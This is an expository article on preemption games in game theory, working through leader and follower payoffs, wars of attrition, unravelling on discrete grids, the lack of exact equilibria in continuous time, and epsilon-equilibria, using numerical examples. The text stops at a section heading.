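# Preemption Games: Timing Contests in Which Each Player Wants to Move Just Before the Other

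## What a preemption game is

A preemption game is a contest over timing in which each player would like to wait but would rather move just before the rival than just after. Suppose two firms are developing similar products. Each product improves with more development time, but the first firm to launch takes most of the customers. Firm A plans to launch on 10 November and firm B on 12 November. If B learns A's date, it does better to launch on 9 November, giving up three days of development to win those customers. If A learns of B's new date, it would prefer to launch on 8 November. Economists have found the same incentive to move before a rival in patent races, hiring and financial trading, and strategists have found it in the decision to strike first in a war.

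Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Preemption games belong to a branch called timing games, in which each player chooses only when to make a single move, such as launching, investing, firing, selling or quitting.

### The three payoffs

Three functions of time describe a timing game between two similar players. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, set them out in this form:

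- the leader payoff L(t) is what a player gets by being the only one to move first, at time t;
- the follower payoff F(t) is what a player gets when the rival alone moves first, at time t;
- the joint payoff M(t) is what each player gets if both move at the same time t.

A player who plans to move at time s, against a rival who plans to move at time r, gets L(s) if s < r, F(r) if r < s, and M(s) if s = r. A follower's payoff therefore depends on when the rival moves, not on the follower's own plan. In many applications the follower still has a decision to make. For example, a firm that loses the race to market can enter later. F(t) is then the value of making that later decision optimally, so the analysis can treat the game as over at the first move.

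A timing game has a first-mover advantage at time t if L(t) is greater than F(t). A preemption game is a timing game with such an advantage over some stretch of time.

In the running example, a prize grows steadily from 0 to 1 as time runs from 0 to 1. The first player to move claims the prize at its current size, so the leader payoff is L(t) = t. The other player gets the follower payoff, which is F = 1/4 at every date. If both players move at the same time, each gets the joint payoff, M = 0. Each player also gets 0 if nobody has moved by time 1.

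At time 0.1, leading is worth 0.1 and following is worth 0.25, so each player would rather the other went first. The two are worth the same at t = 1/4, the preemption point T1. After that, leading is worth more, by a margin that grows to 3/4 at time 1. A player with no rival would wait until time 1 and collect the whole prize. A player who expects the rival to move at 0.8 gets 0.25 by letting the rival go first, 0 by also moving at 0.8, and 0.79 by moving at 0.79.

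A first-mover advantage at a given date means that leading is better than following at that date, but a player may still prefer to wait. At time 0.3, leading yields 0.05 more than following, yet a player who was sure that the rival would not move until 0.9 would wait until just before then and get almost 0.9. In a preemption game, waiting is attractive because L rises over time, and dangerous because L exceeds F. If L exceeded F but fell over time, both players would want to move immediately.

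### The war of attrition

A war of attrition reverses both facts. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines it as a game in which the return to conceding falls over time, but at any moment a player earns more if the other concedes first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals. For example, when two animals compete for a piece of food, both use up energy while they hold out, and the one that stays longer eats.

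The same notation describes this contest. Suppose the food is worth 10 and each minute of waiting lowers each animal's payoff by 1. The "leader" is now the animal that gives up first, so L(t) = −t, and the "follower" gets the food, so F(t) = 10 − t. Each animal would like to quit early but would rather quit just after its rival than just before. Economists have applied the model to price wars, bargaining and firms that stay in a shrinking market in the hope that a competitor will leave.

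The running example is a little like this before T1, because following gives a higher payoff than leading. But because L is rising, neither player loses by delaying or has a reason to give in, so both wait.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A pure strategy in a timing game is a definite date, or the decision never to move. A mixed strategy chooses the date at random, with stated probabilities. Randomising can make sense when a rival would exploit any date it could predict.

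A mixed strategy in continuous time is usually described by its hazard rate, the rate at which a player who has not yet moved does so in the next instant. If one of the two animals holds on for one more short moment, it loses that much time. Its expected gain is 10 times the probability that the rival quits in that moment, which is the rival's hazard rate times the length of the moment. The loss and the expected gain are equal when the rival's hazard rate is 1/10 per minute. At a higher rate the animal would stay, at a lower rate it would leave immediately, and it is willing to randomise only at exactly 1/10. If its rival does not quit first, an animal with a constant hazard rate of 1/10 has about a 37 per cent chance of still being there after ten minutes.

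A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. A known weakness of this definition is that it allows threats nobody would carry out. For example, a shop can threaten to sell at a ruinous loss if a competitor opens next door. If the competitor believes the threat and stays away, neither can gain by changing only its own plan, because the shop never has to sell at a loss and the competitor expects to face ruinous prices if it opens. But if the competitor did open, the shop would lose money by carrying out the threat.

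Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes such cases. It requires the players' plans to be best replies to each other from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. In a timing game, a plan must therefore contain more than a date, because a plan to move at 0.6 doesn't specify what to do if both players are still waiting at 0.7. In *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003) define a full plan as a separate mixed strategy for every possible starting time, where later strategies must agree with earlier ones by the rules of conditional probability.

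When a game has a last possible move, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect plans. It starts with what a sensible player would do at the final opportunity, takes that as given at the opportunity before it, and continues back to the start. This requires each later opportunity to have one immediately before it, which is not the case in continuous time. Riedel and Steg attribute the trouble with pure strategies in continuous time to this feature, which leaves no next period in which to carry out a threat.

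### What a model has to settle first

Two models with the same L and F can lead to different results if they differ in what the players can commit to, what the players can see, or what happens when both move at the same time.

Players in a preemption game may commit to their dates at the outset or be free to revise them as time passes. If firm B enters ahead of firm A and A's date is binding, A enters on schedule and B gets only a short lead. If A can revise, it may see that the best moment has passed and hold off for years, which leaves B alone in the market and makes entering early much more attractive. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the setting. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, defend fixed dates by pointing to promotions that retailers agree with suppliers and to maintenance shutdowns for which manufacturers have already booked crews. They also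 show that when changing a date costs enough, no player would want to change it, so the fixed-date equilibrium survives even if players can revise. In the running example, the first move ends the game, so players can react only to the fact that nobody has moved yet.

Preemption games also differ in whether players can see each other's moves. Imagine two duellists with one bullet each, who may fire after any whole number of seconds from one to six and whose chance of hitting rises by one sixth with each second they wait. One plans to fire at second three and the other at second two. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a 2003 teaching text, works out the result with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. If the guns are noisy, the slower duellist can respond to a miss by waiting until second six, when a hit is certain, so the plan is worth 1/3 on average to that player. If the guns are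 silent, the slower duellist still fires at second three, and the value drops to 0. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race that becomes a war of attrition when each side learns only after a delay that the other has stopped.

A player who is certain that the rival will move now should move too if M is above F, because moving together then beats following. If M is below F, moving together is a collision, and the player should let the rival move alone. A collision is the worst outcome for either player in the running example. Simultaneous investment is also the worst outcome in the model in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015), where leading is the best.

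Riedel and Steg assume that F is never below M because a follower who can still act could respond by moving immediately, so following cannot be worse than moving together. The argument fails when the first move takes away the follower's ability to respond. A depositor who reaches a failing bank second finds nothing left, and an army hit by surprise may have little left to respond with. In those cases M is plausibly above F.

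Some applied work avoids the question by assuming that if both players pick the same moment, a coin toss decides who counts as first. Riedel and Steg object that the risk of moving simultaneously is one of the central features of these situations. In the running example, the coin toss would give each player an average of 0.8 and 0.25, or 0.525, at time 0.8 instead of 0. More generally, it puts M halfway between L and F, and so above F wherever L exceeds F, which removes the collision by assumption. Without the coin toss, players may still collide. Steg's *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) shows when this can happen in equilibria that give both players the same payoff. At dates where L and F differ, both players can put positive probability on the same instant only if M is at least F, or if preemption is under way with L at least F and F above M. In the second case, both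 rush even though each would rather have followed than collided.

### From duels to technology adoption

The mathematics began with duels. According to Linda Kirby's biographical essay, the statistician David Blackwell spent three summers at RAND, the American defence research organisation, from 1948 to 1950, and there studied when two approaching duellists should fire. Blackwell recalled that the noisy version took him and his colleagues about a day, and that the silent version, which was his own idea, was more interesting. Others at RAND extended this work. Girshick wrote a generalisation of the silent duel in 1949, according to RAND's catalogue page *M. A. Girshick*. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that duellists who can vary their rate of fire continuously do not need to randomise in certain cases. Duels are closely related to preemption games but are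 not examples of them, as Laraki and colleagues note, because shooting first does not guarantee a win. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, turned to nuclear forces and examined whether two rational players could reason themselves into attacking because each fears what the other fears.

Economists came to the problem by studying when firms adopt new technology. Jennifer Reinganum analysed firms that commit to adoption dates in advance and found that they must adopt at different times, which she called diffusion. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms respond to each other and got different results. With two firms, the threat of preemption leaves the leader and follower with the same payoff. If the gain from preempting is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt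 late and at the same time. Fudenberg and Tirole also developed a new formal treatment of continuous time that captures what happens in discrete-time games as the periods get shorter. Most later work on preemption builds on their paper.

Much recent research concerns contests that mix preemption with attrition. One example, from September 2026, is Stańczak and Struski's "reverse war of attrition", in which two retailers sell the same good from stock they bought before its replacement cost rose. While both keep the old price, each earns a margin on half the demand, so waiting is profitable in itself. If one raises its price, the other gets all the customers but runs down its stock twice as fast and incurs a penalty for being last, such as from orders it cannot fill.

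Stańczak and Struski place this game outside both standard classes, but the retailers have the same incentives to make small changes in timing as the players in the running example. If their dates differ, the earlier retailer can wait a little longer and still be first, just as a player who planned to move at 0.5 against a rival at 0.8 would rather wait until 0.79. If their dates coincide, either retailer gains by moving slightly sooner, because it loses only a little margin and avoids the penalty. No pair of fixed dates is therefore an equilibrium, and in the only symmetric equilibrium each retailer draws its date at random.

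## How reasoning back from the deadline brings the first move forward

A simple way to make backward induction possible is to let the players move only on a grid of dates, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At each date the two players decide simultaneously whether to move. If neither does, the game goes on to the next date.

The result depends heavily on the joint payoff M. If moving together is better than following, the first move comes forward to the first date. If moving together is worse than following, the players have to randomise, and the first move comes forward only to near the preemption point T1.

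### When moving together beats following

Suppose a pot of money is worth 1 + t at date t, so it grows from 1 at date 0 to 2 at date 1. A player who takes it alone keeps all of it, and the other player gets nothing. If both take it at the same date, they split it equally. If nobody has taken the pot by the end of date 1, both get nothing. In the notation of timing games, L(t) = 1 + t, M(t) = (1 + t)/2 and F = 0.

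At date 1, a player who takes the pot gets 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival takes it too. A player who holds back gets 0 either way. Both therefore take it, and each gets 1.

At date 0.9 the pot is worth 1.9, and both players know they will each get 1 if the game reaches date 1. If the rival waits at 0.9, a player gets 1.9 by taking the pot and 1 by waiting. If the rival takes it, the player gets 0.95 by taking it too and 0 by waiting. Taking the pot is better in both cases, so both players take it at 0.9 if the game gets that far.

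Waiting at date 0.8 is therefore worth only 0.95, while a player who takes the pot alone at that date gets 1.8. So both take it at 0.8, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier date back to date 0, where each gets 0.5, half of what they would have had if both had waited until date 1. In this process, called unravelling, each player moves one date earlier to forestall the other, until no earlier date is left.

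Each step back uses the same comparison. Suppose both players will move at the next date. If the rival waits now, a player gets L by moving now, or M at the next date by waiting. If the rival moves now, the player gets M by moving too, or F by waiting. The reasoning extends back another date as long as L now exceeds M at the next date and M now exceeds F now. In the pot example, L now is 1 + t and M at the next date is (1.1 + t)/2, so the first condition holds easily at every date.

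The backward reasoning fails only if the pot more than doubles between one date and the next. Suppose it is worth 1 now and 3 at the next date, which is the last. A player who expects the rival to wait gets 1.5 by waiting and only 1 by taking the pot now, so both waiting is an equilibrium. Both taking the pot now is also an equilibrium, because a player who waits while the rival takes it gets nothing. Adding dates gives a steadily growing pot less time to grow between them, which makes the unravelling harder to avoid.

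Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, use a market-entry game with this structure, adapted from Simon and Stinchcombe's *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (1989). Two firms each choose when to enter a market. A firm that enters first earns a higher rate of profit while it is alone, and its head start permanently lowers the other firm's earnings. In one 60-second version, each firm earns 20 points if both enter at the start and about 36 if both enter at 24 seconds. Yet if firms can move only at fixed intervals, however short, the only subgame-perfect outcome is for both to enter at the start.

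Calford (2016), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of this work, proves the result without going through the dates one at a time. If entry happened after the first date, a firm that enters no earlier than its rival could do better by switching to the date just before the rival's. Similar reasoning rules out delay when firms randomise. If a firm's plan puts some probability on a date at least as late as any the rival might use, the firm gains by moving that probability to just before the rival's latest date.

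The same proof works for the pot. It gives a slightly stronger result than backward induction because it rules out delay in every Nash equilibrium, including those that rely on threats nobody would carry out.

### When moving together is the worst outcome

On the same grid, the reasoning used for the pot fails at the first step in the running example, where L(t) = t, F = 1/4 and M = 0. If both players planned to move at date 1, each would get 0, and either could get 0.25 by waiting instead. If both planned to wait, each would get 0, and either could get 1 by moving.

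The only way for both players to follow the same plan is to randomise. Let p be the probability that the rival moves at a given date, and let V be the value of going on to the next date if neither moves. A player who moves gets L if the rival waits and M if the rival moves. A player who waits gets V if the rival waits and F if the rival moves. The player is willing to randomise only if the two choices have the same expected payoff:

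(1 − p)L + pM = pF + (1 − p)V

Rearranging gives (1 − p)(L − V) = p(F − M). The left side is what a player can expect to gain by moving when the rival waits, and the right side is what the player can expect to lose by colliding. Solving for p gives

p = (L − V) / (L − V + F − M)

The player should move for certain if the rival is less likely than this to move, and wait if the rival is more likely to.

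No date follows date 1, so V = 0 and p = 1/1.25 = 0.80. A player who waits at date 1 gets 0.25 with probability 0.80 and nothing otherwise, so reaching that date is worth 0.200. This is V at date 0.9, where p = 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. The table repeats the calculation for earlier dates.

| Date | Prize for moving alone, L | Value of going on, V | Probability that each player moves, p | Value of reaching this date |
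|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.74 | 0.237 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.237 | 0.69 | 0.246 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.246 | 0.64 | 0.249 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.249 | 0.58 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.249 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.17 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

At 0.2 and earlier, moving alone gives a lower payoff than continuing, so nobody moves. The first possible move is at 0.3, the first date on the grid after T1 = 1/4.

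When play starts at date 0, the game has a 31 per cent chance of ending at date 0.3, a 73 per cent chance of ending by 0.4 and a 93 per cent chance of ending by 0.5. The players collide in about 22 per cent of games. They reach date 1, where the prize is largest, in about one game in 100,000.

### Why the value settles at the follower payoff

The last column of the table approaches 0.25 even though the prize is worth up to four times as much. A player who randomises is indifferent between moving and waiting, so the value of reaching a date equals the payoff from waiting there, pF + (1 − p)V, where F is the follower payoff and V is the value of continuing. Each step back therefore multiplies the gap between the value and F by 1 − p. In the running example, the gap shrinks from 0.25 after date 1 to 0.05 at date 1, 0.013 at date 0.9 and 0.004 at date 0.8.

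Enlarging the prize does little to help the players, because it makes each of them more likely to grab it. If the prize at date 1 were 10 instead of 1, p at that date would rise from 0.80 to about 0.98, but the value of reaching date 1 would rise only from 0.200 to 0.244, which is still below F.

A high payoff at the end makes little difference either. Suppose each player received 0.6 if date 1 passed without a move. The value of reaching date 1 would be about 0.385, but the values at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would be 0.294, 0.265 and 0.255. The values now approach F from above as we work back from the deadline.

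### Technology adoption on a grid

Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption game combines the two cases. Two firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and the first to adopt gains more revenue from it than the second. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) analyzes this game when the firms can adopt only at discrete times.

Late in the game, the technology is so cheap that a firm wants to adopt as soon as its rival does. On a grid it has to wait for the next date, and this delay makes following slightly worse than adopting together. The reasoning from the pot then applies. A firm that goes first instead of adopting jointly one date later gains a period of extra revenue but pays the higher cost of adopting earlier. A firm that joins its rival now instead of following at the next date pays the same extra cost but gains less extra revenue. Since joining is worthwhile,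 going first must be too, so L now exceeds M at the next date and both firms adopt.

Earlier in the game, the technology is still expensive, and a firm whose rival adopts first does better to wait for the cost to fall. If both adopt at once, each would therefore have done better to wait. At these dates, both firms wait if L is no greater than V. Otherwise, each adopts with the probability p given by the formula.

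Given the value of continuing, there is only one choice at each date that both firms can make in a symmetric equilibrium. Steg concludes that each grid has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium, and shows that the time of first adoption approaches T1 as the grid becomes finer.

### Taking turns

If the players need not follow the same plan, there are other equilibria in which nobody randomises. Steg notes that in the adoption game the firms can take turns, with one of them due to adopt at each date with a first-mover advantage.

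In the running example, suppose that at date 1 player A moves and player B waits. A gets 1 and B gets 0.25, and neither would gain by changing. At date 0.9, A would rather wait for 1 than take 0.9, but B can expect only 0.25 from waiting, so B moves. At 0.8, B would wait for 0.9, so A moves. The players keep alternating back to 0.3, where B moves and gets 0.3 while A gets 0.25. At 0.2, both prefer to wait.

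The players alternate because the prize grows. Laraki and colleagues describe a simpler game, grab-the-dollar, in which the prize stays the same. A player who grabs the dollar alone gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if both grab it, each loses 1. The formula gives p = 1/2, with a value of 0 to each player, and this is the only symmetric equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for exactly one player to grab at each date, even if it is always the same player. When the prize grows, a player due to move at the next date prefers to wait for the larger amount, so the same player cannot have two turns in a row.

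In the running example, both players do better by taking turns than by randomising. When they take turns, the leader gets 0.3, the follower gets 0.25, and they never collide, whereas randomising gives each slightly less than 0.25. But the players need some way to settle whose turn it is, and the rules of the game treat them identically. B moves at 0.3 only because A would have moved at date 1, which they never reach. If the game ended at 0.9 and A had the last turn, A would move at 0.3 instead. The symmetric equilibrium, in which both randomise, is therefore the more natural prediction for players with no history or convention to tell them apart.

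### What the argument needs

Backward induction needs a last date to start from. Suppose instead that the pot grows by 0.1 at every date for ever. Taking it at date 0 is still an equilibrium, but there are now also equilibria in which the players may delay. In one of these, each player takes the pot at date 0 with a probability of about 9.5 per cent, and this probability falls gradually to about 5 per cent by the time the pot is worth 2. At every date, the growth of the pot exactly offsets the risk that the rival takes it. Each player's expected payoff is about 0.95, compared with 0.5 when there is a last date. The proof by contradiction fails here because the rival's plan has no latest date for a player to move just before.

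Reasoning backward doesn't require a last date, though. The adoption game has none, but Steg finds late dates at which adopting alone pays a firm more than any later outcome could. A firm should adopt at such a date whatever it expects its rival to do later, so the backward reasoning can start there.

The players must also know each other's payoffs. When they randomise, A's probability of moving has to make B indifferent between moving and waiting, so it depends on B's payoffs, not A's. Suppose A thinks following is worth 0.25 to B, but it is worth 0.5. At date 1, A moves with probability 0.80, although 0.67 would keep B indifferent. B then gets 0.2 by moving and 0.4 by waiting, so B waits.

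Finally, each player must be confident about how the other reasons. In the pot example, A takes the pot at 0.9 because A expects B to take it at date 1. At 0.8, A must also expect B to have worked out what A would do at date 1. Getting back to date 0 takes ten such steps. Researchers have long asked whether real people follow such steps in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pot. Calford points out that Nash equilibrium assumes players have no uncertainty about what their rival will do.

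Even moderate doubt can make waiting sensible. Suppose A thinks that B will either take the pot at date 0 or wait until 0.5. If B takes it at date 0, A gets 0.5 by also moving at date 0 and nothing by waiting. If B waits, A gets 1 by moving at date 0 and 1.4 by moving at 0.4. Waiting until 0.4 is therefore better for A if A thinks the chance that B will wait is greater than 5/9.

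## Why continuous time may leave no best moment to move

On a grid, a player who expects the rival to move at 0.8 can choose the last date before 0.8, but in continuous time there is no such date. In the running example, moving at 0.79 against this rival yields 0.79, and moving at 0.799 yields 0.799. Whatever earlier date the player picks, the date halfway between it and 0.8 is better. But moving at 0.8 itself causes a collision and yields 0, so no date is a best reply.

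The running example therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies. As with the two retailers, the player with the earlier date gains by waiting a little longer, and players with the same date gain by changing it. The earlier player can't wait any longer only if they move at time 1 and their rival never moves, but then the rival would do better to move at 0.99.

### Following the replies down to T1

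If A plans to move at 0.8, B prefers 0.79, then A prefers 0.78, and so on. The steps can be of any size, but none goes below the preemption point, T1 = 0.25, so T1 looks like the natural place for the undercutting to stop.

Suppose A plans to move at 0.25. The prize is still growing, so A would rather wait until 0.26 unless B would move first. A will keep to 0.25 only if any delay would let B move ahead. For that, B would have to move after 0.25 but before every later time A might choose, and no such time exists. If B plans to move at 0.2501, A can safely wait until 0.25005. If B also plans to move at 0.25, they collide.

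On a grid, B can punish A for waiting by moving at the next date. With steps of 0.1, a player who lets 0.3 pass faces a 38 per cent chance that the rival will move at 0.4. Steg shows that B can't achieve the same effect in continuous time by choosing a random date just after T1 either. Just after T1, leading is worth barely more than following, so A loses almost nothing if B moves first. To make A unwilling to wait, B would have to move at an infinite rate, which amounts to moving at T1 for certain and brings back the collision.

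### When a pure equilibrium exists

The difficulty disappears if moving together is at least as good as following. In the pot example from the previous section, suppose both players plan to take the pot immediately whenever it is still there. A player who holds back gets nothing instead of half. Neither player gains by changing plans, at the start or at any later time, so the plans are subgame-perfect. It doesn't matter that continuous time has no next instant, because if one player hesitates, the other takes the whole pot in that same instant.

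A late joint move can also be an equilibrium if the payoff is high enough. If the running example is changed so that each player gets 1.1 when both move at time 1, both are willing to wait, because a player who moves alone before then gets less than 1. If the joint payoff were 0.9 instead, either player would gain by moving at 0.95, and the undercutting would start again.

Fudenberg and Tirole's technology adoption game can have a range of such dates. According to Steg, the range begins when the payoff from adopting together first matches the best payoff from leading earlier, and it ends when the payoff from adopting together peaks. If that peak is lower than the best leader payoff, there are no such dates.

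In continuous time, grab-the-dollar still has its pure equilibrium, in which one player grabs at time 0 and the other never grabs. The dollar does not grow, so the player who grabs has no reason to delay.

Differences between the players can also create a best moment to move. Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra (2025), in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, describe a case in which one player would like to follow but is unwilling to wait until the other is ready to lead. Suppose this impatient player's payoff from leading peaks at 0.3, while the other player does not want to lead until 0.7 and would rather follow at 0.3 than lead before then. The impatient player moves at exactly 0.3. This preemptive move has a definite best date because the date depends on the player's own peak, not on how close the player can get to the rival's date.

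### Settling for almost the best

A player in the running example who moves at 0.7999 against a rival due at 0.8 gives up less than 0.0001. If players ignore gains that small, the lack of a best reply hardly matters. An ε-equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

Laraki and colleagues prove that every two-player timing game in continuous time has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every positive ε if both players discount later payoffs and the payoffs are bounded and change continuously over time. The players may have different payoffs, and it doesn't matter whether leading, following or moving together is best. If a player does not discount, there is still an ε-equilibrium, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is subgame-perfect.

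The proof cuts time into stretches so short that the payoffs barely change within any of them. It starts from a distant date, at which the game is treated as ending with payoffs of zero, and works backward one stretch at a time. In each stretch, given the value of going on to the next, at least one of a few simple arrangements leaves neither player with much to gain:

- both players move immediately;
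- both players wait;
- one player moves immediately and the other waits;
- one player moves at a random moment in the stretch, so that the other cannot deliberately move at the same time;
- one player moves immediately because the other will otherwise move at a random moment in the stretch.

The last arrangement is a workable substitute for punishment in the next instant. The proof then lets the distant date go to infinity. Because there are only finitely many arrangements, there is a sequence of ever longer games in which the arrangement for each stretch eventually stops changing.

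In the running example, the players can take turns. Let ε be 0.01. Player A has the turn from 0.25 to 0.26, B from 0.26 to 0.27, and so on up to time 1. Whoever has the turn moves immediately, and the other player waits. A player could gain by delaying within their turn, but by less than ε. If they delayed past its end, the rival would move and they would get only the follower payoff. If both players follow these plans, A moves at 0.25 and both get 0.25.

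For a game very similar to the running example, Laraki and colleagues also give an ε-equilibrium in which both players follow the same plan. Each draws a date at random between 0.25 and 0.25 + ε, with all dates equally likely. The chance that they draw exactly the same date is zero. Each gets at least 0.25, and no other plan could yield more than 0.25 + ε.

### Two games that mark the limits

The theorem cannot guarantee an exact equilibrium, even when payoffs stay constant over time. Laraki and colleagues show this with a two-player zero-sum game. Player 1 gets 1 if exactly one player moves first and 0 if both move together or nobody ever moves. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Because player 1 discounts later payoffs, player 1 wants somebody to move alone as soon as possible, while player 2 wants a simultaneous move or a delay.

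Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of almost 1 by moving at a random moment in a very short interval after time 0. Player 2 has no chance of moving at the same moment, so only the short delay reduces player 1's payoff. If player 1 discounts at 5 per cent per minute, choosing a random moment in the first second guarantees more than 0.999.

In an exact equilibrium, player 1 would have to get a payoff of 1, because player 1 could improve on anything less by choosing a random moment from a shorter interval. But a payoff of 1 requires that exactly one player move at time 0 with certainty. If that is player 1, player 2 will move too and cause a collision, and if it is player 2, player 2 would do better to wait. Player 1 needs to move unpredictably and without delay, and can come as close as desired to doing both, but can't fully do both. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the payoff, so player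 1 can get exactly 1 by choosing a random moment from any interval.

With three players, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist. Laraki and colleagues place players A, B and C in a circle, with A followed by B, B by C and C by A. The payoffs again add up to zero and do not change over time:

| Who moves first | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B alone | −1 | 1 | 0 |
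| C alone | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and C | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the game is certain to end at time 0. Then at least one player, say A, must be certain to move. If A moves, B does better by waiting, whatever C does. C then gets 0 by moving and −1 by waiting, so C moves. But if C moves and B waits, A gets −1 by moving and 0 by waiting, so A should wait. This contradicts the assumption that A is certain to move, so the game cannot be certain to end at time 0.

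If the game continues past time 0, each player can move so soon afterwards that the others will almost certainly not have moved yet, and so get almost 1. In equilibrium, each player must then expect almost 1 from continuing. The three players' expected payoffs would total almost 3, but the game's payoffs add up to zero.

The argument also rules out ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, when ε is small enough. In any such equilibrium, the game would continue past time 0 with a probability above a fixed minimum. At least one player would then expect no more than 0 from continuing but could get almost 1 by moving at once. That gain is greater than ε even after it is multiplied by the probability that the game continues.

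Three-player games with constant payoffs do have subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in discrete time, so the problem here comes from continuous time. In discrete time, the earliest opportunity after time 0 is a particular date, which the others may also choose, but in continuous time each player can find a moment before the others are likely to act. Laraki and colleagues still find a pure subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any number of players if all have the same payoffs and differ only in whether they move first.

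### Continuous time as a very fine grid

Another way to repair the theory is to treat continuous time as a grid with infinitely small steps. Simon and Stinchcombe did this for pure strategies in 1989. They took plans written for continuous time, let the players carry them out on finer and finer grids, and defined the outcome as the limit of the results.

When time is divided into discrete steps, a player who sees the rival move can respond at the next step. As the steps shrink, the delay disappears but the order of the moves remains, so two players can move one after the other at the same clock time. In this limit, a firm that enters at 10 seconds in Calford and Oprea's market-entry game gains no head start, because its rival follows at once. Both firms can therefore wait until 24 seconds.

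Yet on every grid, however fine, both firms enter at the start. The two results are compatible because a firm that enters one date before its rival on a fine grid gains only a tiny head start. Waiting until 24 seconds is therefore an ε-equilibrium, with ε shrinking as the steps get shorter. Steg makes the same point about late joint adoption of a technology. Which prediction better fits a fast-moving market depends on whether firms would act on such tiny gains and expect their rivals to do so.

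A short reaction delay restores the reason to enter first, because if a firm needs even a moment to respond to its rival's entry, the rival gets a head start. *A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (2025) describes a line of research in which players cannot change their action again within a small interval, and the interval then shrinks to zero.

Simon and Stinchcombe allow each player only a finite list of actions. Karp, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *On the timing of moves in two-player games*, extend the theory to two-player games in which each player can move at most once and chooses both a time to move and an action from a continuous range, such as a price. Kováč and Schmidt, in *Timing Games*, report that the results closely connect these games to games on discrete grids, which suggests that the predictions don't arise only because time is modeled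 as continuous.

The election model of Schmidt and colleagues uses this framework. Voters prefer one of two candidates when both offer the same policy, so that candidate wants to copy the other's platform, while the other wants to be different. If they must announce their platforms simultaneously, they generally have to randomise, like a goalkeeper who cannot wait to see where a penalty kick goes. If they can choose when to announce, they never do so simultaneously in equilibrium, because either would rather wait an instant, see the other's platform and respond.

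The framework lets a player's plan switch between moving and waiting only a finite number of times, which is an important restriction for preemption games. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out one type of preemption. It also rules out the limit of the turn-taking equilibria in the running example, because the number of turns between T1 and time 1 grows without bound as the steps shrink. Those equilibria don't converge on one leader, because whose turn it is at a given time depends on the step size. If A has the turn at time 1, A also has it at 0.8 when the steps are 0.1, but B has it at 0.8 when the steps are 0.2.

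Being able to respond at once doesn't help in the running example either, because the first move ends the game. Even within the framework, a player may have no best moment to move. In one version of the election model, a challenger wants to announce as late as possible before the game ends. There is no latest moment before the end, so the model has no exact equilibrium, although Schmidt and colleagues regard an announcement just before the election as the only sensible outcome.

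Randomised plans cause another problem as the time steps shrink. In the symmetric equilibrium of grab-the-dollar, each player grabs with probability 1/2 at every date, so the game ends almost immediately when the steps are very fine. Laraki and colleagues point out that the only ordinary continuous-time plan that could match this is to grab at time 0 for certain, which gives both players −1 instead of the 0 they expect on a grid. Fudenberg and Tirole keep the lost information by adding an intensity α(t) to the players' plans. Laraki and colleagues prefer ε-equilibria, which need no new kind of plan and remain approximate equilibria on any sufficiently fine grid.

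### Tossing a coin

The simplest fix is to break ties with a coin toss, as some applied work does. In the running example, this makes T1 an equilibrium date. If both players plan to move at 0.25, each gets a payoff of 0.25 whichever way the coin falls. Waiting would also yield 0.25, and moving earlier would yield less. At any later date, moving at the same time as the rival gives a player an even chance of leading, which is better than following for certain, so both plan to move immediately if the game gets that far.

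Riedel and Steg object that such rules exclude the risk of collision by assumption, and cite a 2005 paper by Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube as an example. How much this matters depends on when the game starts.

If the players in the running example start at time 0, the coin toss does little harm. With it, the predicted first move is at 0.25 and each player's predicted payoff is 0.25. The turn-taking ε-equilibrium gives the same result, and the symmetric equilibria approach it as the grid gets finer.

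But suppose the players discover the prize only when it is already worth 0.8. With a coin toss, both move immediately and expect 0.525 each. In the turn-taking ε-equilibrium, one player gets 0.8 and the other 0.25, and the rules don't determine who gets which. In the symmetric equilibrium on a grid with steps of 0.1, each expects only 0.246, because they often move at the same time. The coin toss gives more than twice that, so it is a poor shortcut for any model in which a sudden change can put the players partway through a race.

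## Randomising over a stretch of time

If both players draw their dates at random from a continuous stretch of time, the chance that they pick exactly the same date is zero, so they avoid collisions without a coin toss. But a player will only leave the date to chance if every date in the stretch is equally good, and that depends on how the rival randomises.

### The gain from waiting and the risk of being forestalled

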